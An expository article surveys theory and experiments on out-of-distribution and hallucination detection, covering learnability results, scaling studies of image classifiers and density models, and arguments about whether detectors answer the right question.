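On a finite space, the linear condition is now also sufficient. The learner can return the function with the lowest average of estimated ID and OOD risk, and both of that function's risks will be close to the lowest in the class. The class of eleven functions, which satisfies the condition on every separable domain, becomes learnable because the learner can tell from the OOD examples which novel input is most common.

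The table shows whether a proper learner can succeed with four classes on ten inputs. The last three columns cover all separable domains, and the OOD examples come from the test-time distribution.

| Class | Normal examples only, target in the class | Normal examples only | Normal and OOD examples | Normal examples and unlabelled test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-all and reject-all (2 functions) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
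| Accept-all and functions that reject one input (11) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intervals and reject-all (56) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| All functions except reject-all (1,023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In practice, the outliers usually come from a different distribution. Let $Q'$ be the distribution of the outliers and $Q$ that of the novel test inputs. If no input is more than $\Lambda$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $Q'$, then

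$$R_Q(h) \le \Lambda\, R_{Q'}(h)$$

for every detector $h$. A varied set of outliers helps because it keeps $\Lambda$ smaller for many possible $Q$. But suppose only 1% of the outliers for a machine are cold faults. A detector that misses all cold faults has an OOD risk of just 1% on the outliers if it catches the rest. If every fault at test time is cold, its OOD risk is 100%, exactly the bound for $\Lambda = 100$.

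If the outliers include no cold faults, the bound gives no protection against them. An interval from 0 to 60 degrees and one from 40 to 60 can fit the training data equally well, but only the second flags freezing temperatures. A learner would still need a reason to prefer the second, such as a reference measure.

### Detecting hallucinations from correct examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's approach to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. It treats the set $K$ of true statements as an unknown language from a known countable collection. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model can produce anything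 outside $K$.

Hallucination detection is provably possible for exactly those collections of languages that a learner can identify in Gold's sense. If a learner can identify the true language $K$, the detector checks more and more of the model's possible statements against the learner's current guess. Conversely, a learner can use a hallucination detector to identify $K$ by running it on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. True statements eventually rule out any candidate that lacks part of $K$, and the detector rules out any candidate that contains more than $K$. The learner guesses the first candidate that survives both tests.

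Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection from correct examples alone is impossible for most collections. Every finite collection satisfies Angluin's condition, so how much this matters depends on which collections are realistic. Detection is also possible for one of the collections they present as impossible, which consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The smallest number in each language identifies it, so a learner that guesses the multiples of the smallest number seen so far is eventually right. This mistake does not affect the theorem, and detection is impossible for the collection of all finite sets plus the infinite one.

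Detection is possible for every countable collection when errors are labelled. Suppose every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label of true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a false statement that the model can produce, so it eventually detects any model that hallucinates and never raises a false alarm.

This detector does not generalise from the errors it was given. It may classify a model as free of hallucinations for an arbitrarily long time before the first relevant error appears, just as a detector trained on hot faults may miss cold ones. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors are needed for reliable detection and whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong.

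Wrong labels are a practical concern because the labels often come from another model. For instance, the detector in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) is trained on answers to questions posed in 2024 and 2025. A language model, GLM-5.1, compares each answer with reference evidence and marks the false passages, so the detector's training depends on how many errors GLM-5.1 catches.

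## Whether larger models detect unfamiliar inputs better in practice

Most OOD detectors in current experiments use an image classifier trained to sort normal inputs into several classes. A scoring rule turns the classifier's internal values into one number, and the detector rejects inputs whose score falls beyond a cut-off. The simplest rule, maximum softmax probability, uses the probability of the most likely class. Other rules use the logits (the raw outputs that softmax converts into probabilities) or the features (the values in the last hidden layer).

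Larger classifiers are often trained on more data and use a different architecture, so simply comparing old and new models can't isolate the effect of size. The studies below mostly report AUC, which is 50% for guessing, or FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its cut-off accepts 95% of ID inputs. FPR@95 is the OOD risk at an ID risk of 5%, and it is 95% for a detector that ignores its input.

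### Changing only the width

In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) trained two convolutional architectures (a plain CNN and ResNet-18) and two transformer architectures (ViT and Swin) on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. They kept the data and depth fixed and varied the layer width from 1 to 128.

Ben Ammar and colleagues were looking for double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. To make the pattern visible, they randomly changed 20% of the training labels. Test error peaks when the network has barely enough capacity to fit every training label. At that size, fitting the wrong labels distorts the network's behaviour on other inputs. A wider network can fit the same labels with less distortion.

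Detection AUC followed a similar course. It generally rose with width, dipped near the point where the network could fit all the labels, and then recovered. Some feature-based rules showed no dip. The table compares the best narrow network before the dip with the widest network. SUN is a collection of scene photographs, and the energy rule combines all the logits.

| Network | Scoring rule | AUC against CIFAR-100, narrow | AUC against CIFAR-100, widest | AUC against SUN, narrow | AUC against SUN, widest |
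|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Maximum softmax | 74.3 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 75.1 |
| CNN | Energy | 70.8 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 59.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Maximum softmax | 71.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Energy | 67.6 | 73.6 | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| Swin | Maximum softmax | 61.9 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 67.9 |
| Swin | Energy | 55.5 | 66.9 | 60.1 | 70.8 |
| ViT | Maximum softmax | 65.2 | 63.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| ViT | Energy | 63.1 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 70.5 |

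The full results contain 84 comparisons, covering the four architectures, seven scoring rules and three OOD datasets. The widest network has the higher average AUC in 61 of them. Twenty of the 23 exceptions involve the CNN, and the other three involve the ViT with maximum softmax probability. A narrow CNN has the highest average AUC against SUN, at 76.1%.

Ben Ammar and colleagues relate these differences to how tightly the features of each class cluster together. The widest ResNet-18, Swin and ViT have tighter clusters than their narrow versions, while the widest CNN has slightly looser ones. Accuracy is a worse guide to detection, since the widest ViT classifies less accurately than the narrow one but detects novel inputs better under six of the seven rules. Four architectures are too few to establish a general pattern.

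They also prove that a simple linear classifier with Gaussian inputs has the same kind of peak. Its OOD risk grows without limit as the number of features it uses approaches the number of training examples. In that proof, OOD risk is the squared gap between the classifier's confidence and an ideal confidence, so the result does not bound the excess risk in the capacity theorem.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ResNets trained without artificial label noise on ImageNet-1k, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-18 has about 12 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 26 million. With maximum softmax probability, ResNet-50 had a lower FPR@95 than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of other kinds of object (77.4% against 83.2%), on Textures (66.2% against 71.0%), and on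 the plants and animals of iNaturalist (70.3% against 73.9%). ResNet-34, which is intermediate in size, did slightly worse on iNaturalist than ResNet-18. Roughly doubling the parameters therefore lowered the rate by four to six percentage points, but ResNet-50 still accepted most of the novel images.

### Large pretrained models

In 2021 Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported a much bigger improvement using vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 categories. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, they raised the best AUC from about 85% to 96%. This became the standard example of the benefits of large pretrained models, but the new models differed from the old ones in architecture and pretraining data as well as size. ImageNet-21k also contains many of the same kinds of animal and vehicle as CIFAR-10, so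 the "novel" classes were missing only from the final stage of training.

Li and colleagues found evidence that this kind of overlap matters when they compared 54 models with ImageNet-1k as the normal data. ImageNet-OOD draws its images from ImageNet-21k, and models pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUC for detecting those images than other models with almost the same classification accuracy.

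The largest model tested, ViT-G/14, has over a billion parameters and was pretrained with DINOv2, a method that learns from a large collection of unlabelled images. With maximum softmax probability, its FPR@95 was 56.2% on ImageNet-OOD and 48.0% on Textures. On Textures, the FPR@95 was 53.5% for ViT-B/14, a DINOv2 model with less than a tenth as many parameters, and 71.0% for ResNet-18. The smaller pretrained model therefore already had much of ViT-G/14's advantage over ResNet-18.

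*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of representation from that of capacity more cleanly by keeping the network the same size. It compares a small DINOv2 transformer's original, frozen features with its features after fine-tuning on a narrow set of images, such as tissue slides, satellite pictures or playing cards. A nearest-neighbour rule scores the inputs in both cases. The OOD inputs are images from other domains or from unseen classes in the same domain. The table gives averages over ten normal datasets.

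| Features used | FPR@95 on other domains | FPR@95 on unseen classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Frozen features as a filter, then fine-tuned features | 3.2% | 65.2% |

Fine-tuning made the network worse at recognising images from other domains. Yang and colleagues explain that training can discard information that does not help to classify the training images. If those images are all tissue slides, this includes the information that separates tissue slides from chest X-rays. They prove that all of this information is lost in an idealised case where the features keep only what classification needs. Real networks keep some of it, as the table shows.

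The combined method in the last row first filters out inputs whose frozen features are unlike those of the training data, then applies the fine-tuned detector to the rest. In one test, a ResNet-50 trained on images of colon tissue accepted 41.0% of chest X-rays under a rule called ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values. Adding the filter reduced this to 0.4%. The filter hardly affects unseen classes from the same domain, because their images resemble the training data in most respects.

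### One architecture, many results

Detection results vary widely even when the architecture is fixed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, using 21 scoring rules and eight OOD datasets. For any one scoring rule, all 56 networks belong to the same hypothesis class, so the size of the class cannot explain the differences among them.

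Among networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the standard training recipe, higher accuracy went with higher AUC (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, also compress the features and narrow the range of the logits, which makes normal and novel inputs harder to tell apart.

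The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUC. The interaction between training recipe and scoring rule accounted for another 21%, far more than either factor alone. The AUC of maximum softmax probability depended heavily on whether the network had classified the normal images correctly. It was 90.7% for correctly classified images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. GRAM, a scoring rule that uses statistics from many layers, had an AUC of 89.7% in both cases.

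The scoring rule can matter even more when training data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on 500 MNIST digits and used characters from Omniglot, a collection of 50 alphabets, as the unfamiliar inputs. Scoring by the highest logit gave an AUC of 5.6%, so it nearly always ranked the unfamiliar characters as more normal than the digits. A nearest-neighbour rule applied to the same network's logits had an AUC of 99.1%.

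They also trained a Bayesian version, which learns a distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. Averaging the logits of 500 networks drawn from that distribution brought the AUC of the highest-logit rule to 99.9%. This comparison doesn't keep capacity entirely fixed, because an average of 500 networks can represent functions that a single network cannot.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to predict which detection rules would suit a network. In convolutional networks, rules based on the margin between classes did best when the novel data resembled the normal data, and distance-based rules became more competitive as the novel data grew less similar. Rules that measure how well a few main directions reconstruct the features had the advantage in fine-tuned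 vision transformers.

A predictor based on eight measurements of how a network's features cluster was fitted on one architecture, VGG-13, and used to recommend scoring rules for another, ResNet-18. It needed no OOD data for the new network. The recommended shortlist reduced the average gap to the best available rule by 55–80%, compared with always using the strongest single rule. However, this figure counts only the best rule on each shortlist, and a user without OOD data would not know which one that was.

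Larger models do better in some language-model experiments. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests guard models, which are language models trained to flag bad behaviour by other models. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, larger guard models caught more failures, with or without OOD detectors. But the best combination of a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model and OOD detectors matched or beat a guard model 20 times larger that had no OOD detector. More varied training data also helped on some other test sets.

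### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

A detector can estimate the probability density of normal inputs instead of using a classifier, and reject inputs where that density is low. A more expressive model should estimate the density better, so greater capacity seems likely to help here.

In a 2019 counterexample, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of deep generative model on CIFAR-10 and found that the models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. A detector that rejected low-likelihood inputs would therefore have rejected the new CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers.

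In 2021 Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued that estimation error was the most plausible explanation. If normal and novel inputs never overlap, the true ID density is zero at every novel input, so a perfect density model would reject them all. But a tiny error can reverse the ranking. Suppose a model's density is 99.9% the true density of normal photographs and 0.1% a density concentrated on house numbers. The average log-likelihood on normal images falls by at most 0.001, which is almost impossible to notice. But the house numbers still receive the higher likelihood if their density is more than about 1,000 times that of the photographs. For a colour image with 3,072 pixel values, a density difference of less than 0.3% per value is enough.

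Zhang and colleagues also proved that no method can be guaranteed to do better than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant. This result resembles the capacity theorem, but it does not suggest that a larger model would remove the difficulty.

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh pointed out in 2021 that even a perfect density model may not be enough to detect novel inputs, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs, as in the earlier example of particles measured by diameter or volume. Some coordinates even make the density of normal inputs uniform, so that it gives no ranking at all. Changing coordinates cannot turn a zero density into a positive one, so the problem arises when novel inputs fall where normal inputs are possible but rare, or when a detector rejects everything below a positive cut-off.

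The later results of Li and colleagues fit both explanations. They trained RealNVP models of several sizes on CelebA, a set of face photographs, and tested them against CIFAR-10. RealNVP learns an invertible transformation that gives each image an explicit density. The models that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but AUC eventually fell as the fit improved. They also tested a diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures, whose images it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never training on them.

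Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a bad density model beats a perfect one at detecting novel inputs. Normal and novel inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model has an AUC of 85.5%. A model centred far to the left fits the normal data very poorly, but it ranks smaller numbers as more normal, so its AUC is 92.1%.

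If the novel inputs were centred on −2 instead, the bad model's AUC would be 7.9%, while the perfect model's would still be 85.5%. The bad model is better only when the designer knows which side the novel inputs are on, and the designer cannot learn that from the normal data.

Another proposal is to reject atypical inputs instead of low-density ones. In a Gaussian distribution with 784 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the point with the highest density is the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 28 units away from it. The origin is therefore very atypical in its distance from the center but typical in the average of its coordinates. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality, like density, depends on which properties of the input the designer chooses.

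### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues criticize classifier-based detectors more broadly. They argue that these detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure of the class or whether the features are unusual, rather than whether the input came from a different distribution.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training did not require it to separate cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis rule, which measures distance from each class while allowing for the spread of the features, had an AUC of 53.7%. The opposite error also occurs, because normal ImageNet photographs that contain several objects can make a classifier unsure of the class. When the normal images were of this kind, the AUC for separating them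 from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

Confidence can be a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on the normal data. When the sentences came from image captions instead, maximum softmax probability had an FPR@95 of 95.6%, slightly worse than a detector that ignores the input. But the task was unchanged, so confidence on the captions may have been justified. Li and colleagues argue that users in this case may want a model that handles the new data well rather than one that rejects it.

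To study scale, one study estimated how much information a model's features contain for telling normal inputs from novel ones. It trained a linear classifier on features from both, although a real detector would not have the novel ones for training, and treated the remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, this error fell slowly across twelve models and was still above 5% for ViT-G/14, and every practical scoring rule did worse than the classifier.

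Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the AUC of the Mahalanobis rule rose by more than ten percentage points on average across four smaller models. But the most useful directions differed between datasets, and those chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. So even if a larger model has more useful features, the learner may have no way to find them.

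"Irreducible" is too strong a word for the error of a linear classifier, because nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors can draw curved boundaries and could in principle separate features that a linear classifier cannot. Still, in the experiments, a substantial error remained under all the methods tested, even after scaling up to ViT-G/14.

The results of Yang and colleagues suggest the best reply to the claim that detectors built from supervised features have no easy fix. A classifier trained only on normal classes may discard information needed for detection, but a detector can get that information from another representation. Yang and colleagues used frozen features and almost eliminated errors on images from other domains, without any examples labelled as OOD. The reply holds at least for novel inputs that look unlike the whole normal domain.

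It is less convincing for new classes within the same domain, where the combined detector still accepted about 65% of novel inputs. It also assumes that broad pretraining has preserved the differences that will matter later. That is likely for the differences between tissue slides and handwritten digits, but much less certain for those between two similar kinds of tissue.

### When an unfamiliar input has a known answer

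Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that abstention is always relative to a hypothesis class. The training data determine the answer to a query if every function in the class that fits the data gives the same answer. Otherwise, the learner has a reason to abstain. An input can be far from the training data and still have a determined answer.

Their example is the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, whose value depends only on the distance $r$ from the origin. The 1,200 training examples have $r$ between 1 and 2.2, and the queries have $r$ between 2.2 and 4. The function repeats whenever $r^2$ increases by $2\pi$, so its value at $r=3$ is the same as at about $r=1.65$, which is in the training range. If this repetition is known, the data determine the answers to the 56.3% of queries with $r$ between about 2.70 and 3.34 or above about 3.68.

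Standard measures of uncertainty wrongly rated the determined queries as more uncertain than the others. The determined queries were farther from the training data on average (1.16 against 0.82), so a distance-based detector was more likely to reject them. An ensemble of six neural networks also disagreed more on them. Its average error was above 4 on both groups, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. A search over mathematical formulas recovered the exact function and answered the determined queries with almost no error.

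The 56.3% figure depends on the hypothesis class. If the class contains every function that fits the data, none of the distant queries has a determined answer. If it contains only those that repeat in this way, 56.3% do. If it contains only the recovered formula, all of them do. Choosing the wrong class is also a risk. When Rocha and colleagues removed sine from the available operations, the search returned a wrong formula without warning. The formula's poor fit to the training data could have revealed the mistake, but a wrong formula can also fit well.

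This experiment tests regression, not OOD detection. An input at $r=3$ comes from outside the training distribution, so a novelty detector would be right to reject it even if the answer is known. But the reasoning about hypothesis classes still applies. Over all separable domains, the normal data never determine whether an unseen input is normal. Assumptions such as a known gap settle this for some unseen inputs, but adding parameters alone does not.

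### Whether the experiments test the theorem

These experiments test whether larger networks detect unfamiliar inputs better on particular data. The capacity theorem concerns guarantees over every separable domain, so benchmark results can neither confirm nor refute it.

The study by Krumpl and colleagues tests 9,408 combinations of network, scoring rule and OOD dataset, but all of them use the same ID dataset, so they cover only eight pairs of normal and novel data. If the normal images never occur in the eight OOD datasets, a single function that accepts every possible normal image and rejects everything else makes no errors on any of the eight pairs. A class containing only that function, accept-all and reject-all meets the theorem's side conditions and has a VC dimension of 1. A learner that always returns that function would get a perfect score on the benchmark, but it would fail if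 the normal data changed. Success with a small model is therefore consistent with the theorem.

A large model can also fail without contradicting the requirement for a near-universal class, since a learner with a large class can still choose a bad function. The 56 ResNet-50 networks show how much this choice matters within one class.

None of the networks comes near the required capacity. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10, and the theorem requires a VC dimension of at least one less than this number over all separable domains on that space. Widening a network from 1 to 128 units per layer doesn't meaningfully reduce the shortfall, so the gains from greater width must come from something else, such as better features for the benchmark data.

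A closer test would need an input space small enough to enumerate. With ten inputs, an experimenter could train networks of different widths on each of the 1,022 ways to divide the inputs into nonempty normal and novel groups, trying several probability distributions for each. A network too narrow to represent a division would make errors on it no matter how much data it had. A wide enough network could represent every division but might still learn to classify all inputs as normal.
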